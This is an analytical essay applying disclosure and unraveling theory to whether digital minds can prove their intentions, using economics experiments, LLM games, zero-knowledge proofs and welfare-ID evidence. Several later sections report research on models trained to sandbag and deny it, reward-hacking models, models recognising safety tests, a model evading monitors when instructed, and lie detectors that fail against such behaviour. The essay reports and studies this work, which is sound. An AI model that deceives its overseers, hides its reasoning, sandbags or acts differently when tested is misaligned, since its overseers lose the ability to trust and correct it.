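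Players who learned that they had guessed too high lowered their next guess, but those who learned that they had guessed too low didn't change theirs significantly. In the New York game, the best response to silence was to guess 1.5, which earned 98.5 points on average. Guessing 1 earned only 1.8 points less than that, while guessing 3 earned 25.8 less, so a receiver unsure how sceptical to be would have done much better to be too harsh than too generous. Under the savings fund's loss rule, being too harsh is also the smaller mistake whenever silent minds average below 0.25, because terms of 0 are then closer to the right terms than terms of 0.5 are.

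Receivers learn less reliably from statistics about other people's behaviour. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some players how often senders had reported each number. The 2015 paper reported that receivers' guesses improved, but the 2018 revision found no significant change, and if anything the guesses rose. This makes receivers harder to educate, because a regulator could easily publish such statistics but could hardly tell every diner a restaurant's hygiene grade after each meal.

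Earlier experiments came closer to full unraveling. In 1989, Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey had people bid against one another for assets whose quality the seller could disclose. The quality of the undisclosed assets and the prices people paid for them both fell toward the lowest level. Jin and colleagues caution that the auctions in such experiments leave room for other biases. They attribute the difference in their own results largely to the lack of feedback.

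### Vague statements and mixed motives

Senders in these games could give only the exact number or nothing. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, let senders disclose any range that contained the truth. If the receiver might be naive, a sender does best to choose a range that starts at the true number and extends upwards. Someone with a 3 would say "between 3 and 5". A sceptical receiver, like Grossman's rational buyer, takes this to mean 3, as if the sender had given the exact number, but a naive one may take it to mean 4.

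Senders did use vagueness in this way, and they benefited from it. Requiring them to be precise made their statements easier to interpret, but fewer types disclosed anything, and *Spin Doctors* reports that silence also misled the naive receivers. A mind that proves only that its type is above 0.5 would therefore get terms of 0.5 from a sceptical fund and perhaps 0.75 from a naive one. It could then keep some privacy without losing money, but only at the naive fund's expense.

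Receivers also find silence easier to interpret when it is clear what the sender wants. *Communication with evidence in the lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) represents each game as a diagram, with an arrow from each type to any type it would like to pass for. In the savings example, every arrow points upwards, so a receiver can always identify the worst type that might be silent. But suppose a firm has three departments, and minds suited to trading want to do research, those suited to research want to audit, and those suited to auditing want to trade. The arrows then form a loop, so there is no worst type for the firm to suspect.

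Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that receivers did better in games without loops and senders did better in games with them. Senders disclosed everything when their interests matched the receiver's and made vague statements otherwise. Both groups mostly behaved as though they could rule out obviously bad moves, but not as though they had worked out the full equilibrium. A fund deciding how far to trust an applicant is the receiver in a game without loops.

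### When the hidden fact is personal

People may be more reluctant to disclose facts about themselves than to disclose a random number. Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann (2015) tested this with players who acted as workers and could pay to reveal their productivity. A computer with a fixed strategy played the employer, so no human employer could misread silence. Workers still revealed their productivity less often than the theory predicts, and even less often when the instructions described it as personal information about their health.

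Silence can therefore persist even when the receiver makes no mistakes, if disclosers don't act in their own interest. But the effect might be weaker outside the laboratory. Some workers may not have realised that they would gain by paying, and people who lose a job or a loan by keeping quiet have more reason to work out whether disclosing would help them than players in an experiment do.

*Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst* (Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments in which people judged others who had either answered personal questions or chosen not to. The questions covered subjects such as drug use, poor grades and sexually transmitted diseases. When choosing someone to date or hire, observers preferred people who admitted questionable conduct to people who declined to answer. Refusing also counted against people when the hidden fact was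 flattering, such as giving blood. Observers were harsh when the person had chosen not to answer, and their judgments reflected a loss of trust.

This is more severe than the theory requires. A fully sceptical receiver treats a silent person as the worst type, but these observers could rank silence below an admission of bad conduct. One explanation is that admitting something embarrassing is itself a sign of honesty. In most markets honesty is separate from the quality for sale, but honesty is what the savings fund is trying to judge. A reserved mind of type 0.9 could suffer twice from refusing, because the fund might suspect it of hiding a poor result and also distrust it for holding things back.

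The people deciding whether to answer didn't foresee this. Many withheld unflattering information when admitting it would have made a better impression. Like the players who held a 2 in the secret-number game, they expected silence to be safer, but here they were mistaken.

These results probably differ from those of the secret-number game partly because they involve a direct question. An unanswered question about drug use stands out on a form, and observers wonder why it was left blank. The closest parallel for a digital mind is a case where a fund asks every applicant for a proof and one refuses.

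### Salad dressing, restaurants, cars and films

Consumers often don't notice that anything is missing. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after a 1990 American law made nutrition labels compulsory. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings didn't. Unraveling had begun but then stopped, because the unlabelled dressings still differed widely in fat content. After labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels would not have hurt those dressings.

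Salad dressing is a hard case for the theory. As Peppet pointed out, fat content has no obvious worst value for shoppers to assume. Nobody can taste it accurately enough to learn from experience, either. Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better for qualities that people notice quickly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy or a T-shirt keeps its colour.

From 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether to have their hygiene grades published. Benjamin Bederson, Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues (2018) found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a published grade, although publishing took little effort. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often. Among those with an A, however, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that had barely earned it, so a diner who took silence to mean a dirty kitchen would often have been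 wrong. Bederson and colleagues think that the best restaurants stayed silent to set themselves apart, as in the countersignaling outcome of the false-modesty model.

Film studios sometimes release a film without first showing it to critics. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 films with wide American releases and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 percent higher box office takings, after allowing for the films' quality. Audiences tended to be disappointed by these films. This suggests some filmgoers did not realise why there were no reviews. It is not proof, because studios choose which films to withhold and may pick those that would have sold well despite bad reviews.

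Buyers of used cars seem more alert to missing information. In the eBay Motors study that Peppet cites, Gregory Lewis found that cars sold for more when the seller posted more photographs and a fuller description. This is partly because sellers of better cars have more to show, but it also fits Peppet's point that buyers are suspicious of a bare listing. Unlike shoppers choosing a salad dressing, car buyers are making an expensive purchase, will see the car within days, and can tell which of the dozens of listings they browse have few photographs.

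College admissions officers are experts, but they don't always want to be sceptical of silence. Michael Conlin, Stacy Dickert-Conlin and Gabrielle Chapman studied two American liberal arts colleges that let applicants withhold their scores on the SAT, a standard entrance test. Colleges report average scores to the organizations that rank them, so a college can benefit when a low scorer stays silent. These two were more likely to admit a silent applicant if her score would have lowered the average. A savings fund that had to publish the average proven type of the minds it employed would have a similar reason to welcome silent applicants.

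### Language models as receivers and disclosers

No published experiment appears to have tested language models on the secret-number game or one equally simple. The closest test is *MixTalk*, a game introduced in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). One model plays a sender, such as a job applicant, and another plays a receiver, such as a recruiter. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about its case and decides which to mention. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can check only a few of them per game before estimating all the facts. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, played every combination of the two roles.

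Mahmud and colleagues measured how far each receiver's estimates of unmentioned facts fell below those facts' expected values. A score of 0 means the receiver assumed average values, as a naive fund does. With 12 facts, all five models scored slightly above 0, between 0.03 and 0.10. With 24 facts, where senders left out much more, three of them scored between −0.02 and 0.

On this evidence, the models were mildly suspicious of silence in the smaller game, and at least three of them showed no suspicion in the larger one. The game is a weak test of unraveling, though, because senders paid for each claim and wanted the receiver to be accurate about some facts and to overestimate others. An omission therefore often had an innocent explanation, and even a perfectly rational receiver might not have assumed the worst.

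Models that omitted a lot suffered for it to some extent. Gemini 3 Flash omitted the most as a sender, which made receivers more pessimistic and hurt its results. Across the five models, those that did better in one role mostly did worse in the other. Gemini 3 Flash was one of the best receivers, while Kimi K2 Thinking was a strong sender and a weak receiver. This only partly resembles the Harvard players, among whom the same people were shrewder as senders than as receivers.

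In one variation, Mahmud and colleagues let the receiver see the truth about every fact that the sender mentioned. The sender, Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver, GPT-5 mini, judged the facts most accurately in this version and was less pessimistic than when claims went unchecked. Under the unraveling argument, it should have been more pessimistic. But here too omissions had an innocent explanation, since senders paid for claims in this version and not in the unchecked one. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

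Models that bargain over prices seem more trusting still. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a model that knew the other side's price rarely lied outright but often misled its opponent or withheld useful facts. A language model rated how credulous the less informed side had been from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. The ratings were generally 2 or higher, and uninformed sellers in some pairings reached 2.6. When neither side knew the other's price, models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored lower, between 1.4 and 1.8. So these models were least suspicious when their opponent knew more than they did, which is when a receiver should worry most about silence.

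*Security Awareness in LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models confidential information and measured how much they revealed in an environment that claimed to be secure. Sometimes the claim came with an attestation, a check on whether it was true. All ten models revealed less when the check failed than when there was only the claim, by 40 to 99 percent. A fully sceptical model that knew a check was available would have treated a missing check as a failed one. The models may not have had reason to think one was available, so the result shows only that they don't assume the worst by default.

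Models may reveal more than they should when they are the ones disclosing. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play Chameleon, a party game in which every player but one knows a secret word. The players who know the word give hints to prove it to one another while trying to keep the outsider from guessing it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models could identify the outsider but gave the word away, and they won far less often than even trivial strategies would. A digital mind like this might never get to stay silent deliberately, because it would already have revealed a good deal to the fund in conversation.

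### Which receivers come close to the theory

The receivers who come closest to full scepticism about silence get quick, repeated feedback on cases where somebody stayed silent. The Harvard experiment is good evidence for this, because feedback was the main difference between the players who reached full scepticism and those who didn't. Higher stakes did little by themselves. The effect of expertise is harder to assess, because the experts in these studies were admissions officers, who had their own reasons to accept silence. A bank or an insurer is probably more like the players with feedback than like a shopper, because it sees thousands of cases and learns which customers default or crash.

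A digital receiver wouldn't have to learn scepticism from experience if its owner could instruct it to be sceptical. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can follow such instructions. They gave models evidence from historical London criminal trials in three stages and asked for a verdict after each. Large models came fairly close to correct probabilistic reasoning without instructions, and could also follow a formula for a different way of updating beliefs. Smaller models struggled until they had extra training.

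The trials don't test how models interpret silence, because every model eventually saw all the evidence. But a sceptical fund only needs to offer 0 to any applicant that could prove its type and hasn't, which is a much simpler rule than the formulas these models followed. Once the fund's managers understand the unraveling argument, every copy of the model they use can apply it, whereas human receivers each have to learn it for themselves.

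Strategic ability also varies greatly between models. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compared five models with theory in 62 persuasion games, and only two matched it well enough to be used in the rest of the study. Both had been trained to reason at length before answering. Stronger models have appeared since, so the mild scepticism of the *MixTalk* receivers is a poor guide to the models a fund could use now. The *MixTalk* models also had no record of earlier cases to learn from. When Mahmud and colleagues gave the Grok receiver a summary of how the most successful receivers had checked claims, its results improved, mostly because it wasted fewer checks.

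So digital receivers with no special instructions would probably be too trusting at first, as the New York students were. A fund that had thought about the problem could make its receivers as sceptical as the theory assumes. Competition would favour the sceptical funds, because naive ones would attract the worst of the silent minds.

Intentions are hard to learn about from experience, however. A shopper can find out what is in a box of cereal by opening it, but a fund may employ a disloyal mind for years before that mind has a good chance to steal, so some funds could stay naive for a long time. A sceptical fund that turns away silent applicants never sees what they would have done with its savings, so it can go on assuming the worst about silence even if most of them were honest.

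## Can a mind prove its intentions?

A sceptical fund can hold silence against a digital mind only if the mind could have proved something. If nobody knows how to prove good intentions, every applicant is silent for the same innocent reason and unraveling never starts. The applicant for the savings job would have to establish three things:

- The mind that the fund examines is the one that will manage the money.
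- That mind intends to keep its promises.
- It will go on intending to, and its owner won't replace it with a different mind.

Cryptography is well suited to questions about a mind's identity and can help with later changes to that mind, though with drawbacks. It can't prove what a mind intends until someone works out how to recognize an intention inside it.

### Proving which mind is running

A maker can commit to a specific mind by publishing a commitment, a short string computed from all of the mind's parameters (the numbers that make up a neural network). The string need not reveal anything about the parameters, and nobody can feasibly find a different mind that matches it.

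*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this idea. An auditor chooses a measure, such as how well a model refuses harmful requests, and the range of scores it will accept. The auditor picks the test questions only after the maker has committed to a model, so the maker can't tailor the model to them. The maker then runs the model and proves in zero knowledge that the committed model earned the reported score. A savings fund could use this method to test a mind with temptations the fund chooses, without seeing the mind's parameters.

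Privacy then depends on who chooses the questions. Liang and colleagues mention that an auditor could measure how well a model predicts a particular text, because a text it predicts very well may be one it memorized in training. The proof would reveal only that score, but the score could show that a mind had read a client's medical file.

A fund could also check that an applicant matches a mind it already trusts. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* describes a similar method that Princeton researchers proposed for nuclear disarmament in 2014. An inspector would pass neutrons through a trusted warhead and a second one to confirm that they were identical, without measuring the secret design of either. The comparison is easier with digital minds, since identical minds can have identical commitments. But the method requires a mind whose intentions somebody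 already trusts.

### How large a mind a proof can cover

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues pointed out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that agents who rely on one another's parameters need proof that the others are running the parameters they report. At the time, proof systems could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, an early language model. Lim and Yong have since applied a partial proof to a much larger model in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026). The table compares their result and the one from Liang and colleagues with timings from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The tests used different equipment and proved different things, so the times show only the rough scale.

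| Source | Model | What the proof covered | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | Processing 16 tokens (words or parts of words) | 526 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One complete run | 388 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | The main operations only | 131 seconds |
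| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 5 of 163 pieces of one run | 1,259 seconds |

Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. For the complete run of the 7-billion-parameter model, checking took 2.4 seconds and proving took 388. At that rate, a fund that wanted a proof for each of 1,000 decisions a day would need about four and a half days of proving for every day of work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes even the systems built for realistic language models as "early-stage infrastructure".

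Lim and Yong's result is the largest, though it proves the least. Their system commits to the values that pass between all 163 pieces, then proves the first piece, the last piece and three others drawn at random. If exactly one of the 161 middle pieces were false, the draw would include it less than 2 percent of the time. If the same fault persisted, an auditor would need 37 audits for an even chance of finding it. Lim and Yong also do not claim zero knowledge, so the proof might leak information about the model.

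Their proofs are about a converted copy of the model that works in whole numbers. In their tests, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's only about 85 percent of the time, so a proof that the copy behaves well is weak evidence about the original. The fund could avoid the problem by using the copy, if it manages money well enough.

### Proving that the mind won't change

The owner could prove that one mind resists temptation and then let another run the account. The fund could prevent this only by asking for proofs about the decisions themselves or by controlling the computer. Lim and Yong note that a commitment binds particular parameters and "not a marketing name".

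Keeping the parameters fixed may not be enough either. A digital mind's memories and instructions can change while it works, and the same parameters may produce very different conduct under different instructions. The commitment would have to cover everything that shapes the mind's decisions, so a mind that learns as it works would keep breaking it. The mind could instead commit to a rule about which changes are allowed, such as retaking the original test after each one, but proving that it followed the rule would take much more work.

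Sun and colleagues also point out that a commitment can guarantee how a program responds to its inputs without guaranteeing that the inputs are true. A mind committed to paying only genuine invoices could still pay a forged one. Agents that don't want to reveal their parameters might rely on a go-between to vouch for them, but the go-between would have reason to take bribes, since no single agent could prove the cheating.

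### From a computation to an intention

A fund could know exactly which computation a mind performs and still not know whether it amounts to an intention to keep a promise. One way to close this gap is to define the intention as what the mind would do in every situation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from code how every program will behave. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. But tests can cover only a tiny sample of a mind's behaviour, because a mind that recognises 50,000 different tokens could receive about 10⁷⁵ different messages just 16 tokens long.

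Lin and colleagues suggest a way around this for simpler agents. They represent an agent's strategy as source code that a language model can interpret, and have tried this on small coordination games. A digital mind could similarly hand control of the savings to a short program that the fund can read. The fund would then need to trust the program instead of the mind, but only for decisions simple enough to write down in advance. Managing savings well probably requires judgment that nobody can reduce to a short program, which is why the fund wanted a mind.

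The other way is to find the part of the mind that represents its plans. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model and scores them for one property, such as lying. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a probe gave a particular score to a committed mind without revealing anything else, but it couldn't show that the probe measures what its makers think it does.

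### Lie detectors for language models

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two were probes. A third asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and judged it by how strongly it leaned towards each answer. The fourth was a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Guessing scores 0.5.

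The detectors did fairly well when a model had instructions to lie. The probes and the question-based detector had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way, such as deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English, and to deny it when asked. The median scores fell to 0.65 for one probe, 0.52 for the other and 0.50 for the question-based detector. The model that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. A savings fund would worry more about an aim that a mind acquired in training than about an instruction to lie, so these lower scores are the relevant ones.

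Published error rates can also be wrong. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the study's code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73 percent.

The tests are hard to improve because researchers need examples of models that are definitely lying. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only study lies that some method already detects. A model might also have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and could then deny the goal honestly and pass. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but that researchers are far from being able to make a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal"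 with 95 percent confidence.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for falsified work. A probe caught 57 percent of the records in which an agent had falsified something, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of neutral turns. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent, it caught only 19 percent. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the internal states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The probe therefore detected signs of dishonest work in the records without examining the internal states of the agents that did the work.

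### Thoughts that a model doesn't voice

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces it. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much a pattern inside the model raises the chance that the model will say that word now or later, averaged over many texts. At any one moment in the model's processing, the lens can list the words that the model is poised to say, whether or not it ever says them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares what the lens finds to a person's deliberate plan about where to shop, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts posture.

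The researchers tried the lens on models with known hidden aims. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was about to answer an ordinary coding request, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a comparison model showed almost none. Another had learned to please its grading system by exploiting that system's biases, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23.

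There is also some evidence that these patterns guide behaviour, which would make them closer to intentions than patterns that only accompany it. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to reflect on ethical principles when asked, and its score on a test of dishonest reporting fell from 0.25 to 0.07 (lower is better), even though the test never asked it to reflect. When they removed the patterns for words related to ethics, the score rose to 0.22.

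But the lens gives a list of words without showing how they fit together. "Steal" could appear whether a mind is planning a theft or guarding against one. In another experiment, the researchers told models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial. An examiner who treated every such word as a plan would accuse minds of planning things they were trying not to think about.

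The lens also casts doubt on tests that use staged temptations. During some safety tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Suppressing these patterns sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model hadn't shown before. So if a mind recognises a test, even a rigorous proof that it scored well is little evidence of how it would treat real savings.

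The written reasoning that gave Cooney and colleagues their best results may be getting less useful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed the model to avoid its monitors, the model sometimes did. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall, and reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depended at all on the written reasoning, part of the drop could be because the reasoning revealed less.

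Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that runs a model's layers repeatedly, had alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. If they are right, minds could become harder to vouch for as they become more capable.

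### Why an honest mind might refuse a noisy test

Any test of intentions that the fund could use soon would make mistakes. Suppose that 2 percent of minds mean harm, and that a test flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 minds, it flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only about 27 percent of the flagged minds mean harm, because there are so many more honest minds than harmful ones. The test is still informative, because a mind that passes has only a 0.2 percent chance of meaning harm.

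An honest mind that knows these figures has a good reason to decline the test. Suppose the fund hires any mind that is at least 95 percent likely to be honest. An untested mind is 98 percent likely to be honest, so the fund would hire it. A mind that takes the test gets the same job if it passes and nothing if it fails, so an honest volunteer trades a certain job for a 95 percent chance of one. If every mind sees this, none takes the test, and the fund learns nothing from a refusal.

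This arrangement can collapse. If more than 600 of the honest minds take the test anyway and none of the harmful ones do, harmful minds make up more than 5 percent of those who refuse, and the fund stops hiring untested minds. Everyone then has a reason to take the test, including the harmful minds, for whom a one in ten chance of passing is better than certain rejection. The fund then hires two harmful minds instead of 20, but it turns away 49 honest ones.

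The risk to an honest mind grows if the fund repeats the test. If the fund tested every month and the errors were independent, 46 percent of honest minds would fail at least once in a year. A digital mind could also lose much more than one job to a false alarm if the fund applied the result to all of its copies.

How much a refusal reveals depends on what minds know about their own results. Suppose the test always gives the same mind the same result, and each mind can try it in private before deciding whether to take it officially. The minds that would pass take the official test, and the 67 that would fail refuse. A mind that refuses then has the same chance of harmful intent as one the test flags, 27 percent. If the fund's terms equal the chance that a mind is honest, a mind that refuses gets 0.73. With a perfect test, only harmful minds would refuse, and they would get 0.

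With the error rates that *AgentDecept* reports, and again assuming that 2 percent of minds are harmful, 37 percent of flagged minds would mean harm at the looser threshold and 28 percent at the stricter one. The stricter threshold does worse because it halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the correct ones. Passing it lowers the chance that a mind means harm only from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, so good minds would gain almost nothing by volunteering, and unraveling would hardly start. These figures also overstate how well the test would work, because the false-alarm rates are for single turns and a mind with a long record has many turns in which to set off the probe.

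A zero-knowledge proof doesn't remove this reason for refusing, because it can keep a mind's memories secret and still certify a false alarm. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* limits its claim to cases with no significant risk, and a mistaken verdict is a significant risk. The essay also describes zero-knowledge proofs as ready for confidential data that is small in volume, already authenticated and in a form that an algorithm can interpret. A mind's parameters are large in volume, and no algorithm can yet interpret them as intentions.

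The timing of a refusal can make it more suspicious. Lim and Yong note that whoever runs the model may refuse to continue after seeing which pieces the auditor has drawn. A mind that declines every test may fear a false alarm. Agreeing to an audit and withdrawing after the draw is harder to excuse, because the draw doesn't change the risk of a false alarm for a mind whose computation is correct throughout.

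## What minds that cannot produce a proof stand to lose

Some minds stay silent because they can't produce a proof, unlike a mind that chooses to decline a noisy test. A human applicant to the savings fund can't hand over a brain for inspection. A digital mind may run on a design that nobody can read, or its owner may keep inspectors away from the file. The mind may also be unable to afford a proof. An inspector may also find no clear answer because the mind's motives conflict.

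Their silence gives cover to minds with poor results, and the minds that have no proof pay for it.

### How the penalty grows

Suppose again that proofs are free, that a share p of minds can give one, and that this ability has nothing to do with type. Minds that can't give a proof then average 0.5, but they get the terms for silence, t. Jiang, in *Module 4*, of the Duke lecture slides, writes the condition that determines t in a form that shows who gains from this. With types spread evenly from 0 to 1, it becomes

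(1 − p)(½ − t) = pt²/2.

The share of minds that can't give a proof, multiplied by what each loses on average, equals the total gain of the minds that could give a proof but hide it. So everything the first group loses through worse terms goes to the second.

| Share of minds that can give a proof | Terms for silence | Average loss of a mind that can't | Combined loss of such minds, per 1,000 applicants |
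|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 43 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 26 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.41 | 4 |

As proof spreads, the penalty on each mind that can't give a proof grows almost fivefold, while the combined loss of these minds falls by nine-tenths. Fewer of them are therefore left to object when the penalty is heaviest. They also become harder to believe. When 99 percent of minds can give a proof, only a tenth of the silent ones truly can't, and the other nine-tenths would falsely claim the same.

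The penalty for having no proof falls mostly on good minds. When 99 percent of minds can produce a proof, a mind of type 0.9 without one loses 0.81, while a mind of type 0.05 without one gains 0.04 because observers confuse it with better minds.

The fund also loses by misjudging these minds. Before anyone could prove anything, its expected loss on each applicant was 0.083. When 99 percent of applicants can give a proof, its loss on each one that can't is 0.25, three times as much, because it now treats an average mind as one of the worst. But only ten in every 1,000 applicants can't give a proof, and the fund's average loss over all applicants is just 0.003.

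Jiang's slides also show that silence is worth less when the receiver starts with a lower opinion of everyone, or when types vary more widely around the same average. Both are likely for a new kind of mind that few people have dealt with. If low types are the most common, the average is one third, and nine minds in ten can give a proof, silence is worth 0.15, compared with 0.24 when all types are equally common.

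### Inability that others can see

These figures assume that the fund can't tell whether an applicant is unable or unwilling to give a proof. With humans it usually can. Nobody expects a human applicant to produce a file of his mind, so his silence reveals nothing. The fund gives him the average terms for humans, just as everyone got average terms before proofs existed.

A human who cannot prove his intentions can still lose out to a digital mind that can. If humans average 0.5, a digital mind that proves it is type 0.6 gets better terms than a human of type 0.9, and if there is only one job, the human doesn't get it. His protection would also weaken if brain scanning improved enough to let some people prove their intentions, because the fund would then wonder why the others hadn't.

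The fund can see that a digital mind runs on an unreadable design, but not why its maker chose that design. If an owner withholds access, the fund may not know whether the owner or the mind refused. An owner who has already looked inside has more reason to refuse if the result was bad, so bad minds would be more likely to be unable to give a proof. If nine minds in ten could give a proof and the rest averaged 0.3, the fund would value a silent mind at 0.17. If the rest averaged 0.7, better than the other applicants, the fund would still value a silent mind at only 0.30.

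A mind that can't afford a proof has a different problem. The proof might earn back many times its cost, but the mind has to pay for it first, and a lender that doesn't know the mind's type faces the same uncertainty as the fund.

### People without records

Many people already lack documents that others take for granted. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimates that 2.7 percent of American adults, or 7.0 million people, had no credit record in 2020, down from 5.8 percent in 2010. Lenders use this record of past borrowing to assess applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American agency that published the estimate, had earlier put the 2010 figure at 11.0 percent, mainly because its data left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Another 9.8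 percent of adults in 2020 had a record too thin or too old to score. About one adult in eight therefore had no usable score in 2020, compared with nearly one in five in 2010.

According to the CFPB's *New research report on the geography of credit invisibility*, creditworthy people can have trouble getting credit because they have no credit record. Their position differs somewhat from that of minds that cannot produce a proof, because lenders get credit records from agencies and not from the borrower. Somebody with a bad record usually can't hide it by saying nothing, so lenders have less reason to suspect that a person with no record is concealing one. These people still have trouble getting credit, which suggests that silence is penalized less, but still penalized, when others can see that it comes from inability.

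Proof of identity is a more basic requirement. According to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, more than 800 million people have no official proof of who they are, down from just over a billion in 2017. Over half of them are children whose births nobody registered. About 41 percent of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card, which cuts them off from phone calls and mobile money. Sellers probably turn them away more because rules require document checks than because they suspect the customer, but the effect on the customer is the same.

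The World Bank's figures also show that some groups are less able to give a proof than others. In Niger, men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have an ID. A receiver who knew this could interpret silence differently for each group. In the savings example, the best estimate for a silent person is 0.41 if half of their group can give a proof, and 0.09 if 99 percent can. A receiver who applies one rule to everybody ignores this difference, which mostly harms the group with fewer documents.

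The best evidence of what happens when an institution starts to demand proof comes from India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used randomized and natural experiments to study reforms that required biometric identification in the country's largest welfare programme. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point during the reforms. Drèze and other critics dispute the gain, calling the paper's summary of its findings misleading and the result "pain without gain".

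Officials in the state of Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018 that they took to belong to "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that a sample survey by the research centre J-PAL found that close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. The officials' scepticism was therefore wrong almost nine times in ten, whereas scepticism is usually right in the savings example at 99 percent, where nine silent minds in ten are hiding something. The fund in that example knows how many minds have no proof, but a real institution has to guess. If it guesses too low, it will treat the people it excludes as evidence that its suspicions were justified.

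### Honest people who fail

Some honest people can take a test but can't pass it. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American review of the scientific evidence, gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supported. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter threshold would fail only 39 loyal employees but would let eight spies pass.

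These errors may affect some people more than others. The review found some evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups, or who are believed to be guilty, can show the same physical reactions as liars. It also described problems with broad questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. Someone unsure what counts may feel that he is lying when he tells the truth. A mind with mixed motives would face the same difficulty if an inspector asked whether it intended to be loyal.

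Polygraph results at U.S. Customs and Border Protection give some idea of how many honest people such a test might exclude. The Associated Press reported in The Durango Herald that about 65 percent of the agency's applicants failed the polygraph, compared with an average of 28 percent at eight other law enforcement agencies. The agency had earlier told the Senate that about 22 percent of applicants who didn't take a polygraph failed the full background investigation, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010).

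Suppose both figures apply to the same 100 applicants. The polygraph rejects 65, but at most 22 of those would have failed the investigation, so at least 43 would have passed it. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years and a polygraph session can draw out admissions that an investigation would miss. But unless the later applicants were far worse than the earlier ones, the agency turned away many people it would otherwise have hired.

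The National Research Council warned that agencies can lose skilled staff, some because of a false alarm and others because they fear one. Such losses hurt the receivers as well as the people they reject.

### Paying for proofs

The simplest remedy is to help more minds produce a proof. Peppet expects that people whose verified records depend on government databases will ask the state to subsidize access to those databases. A public body could similarly pay for inspections of digital minds that can't afford them.

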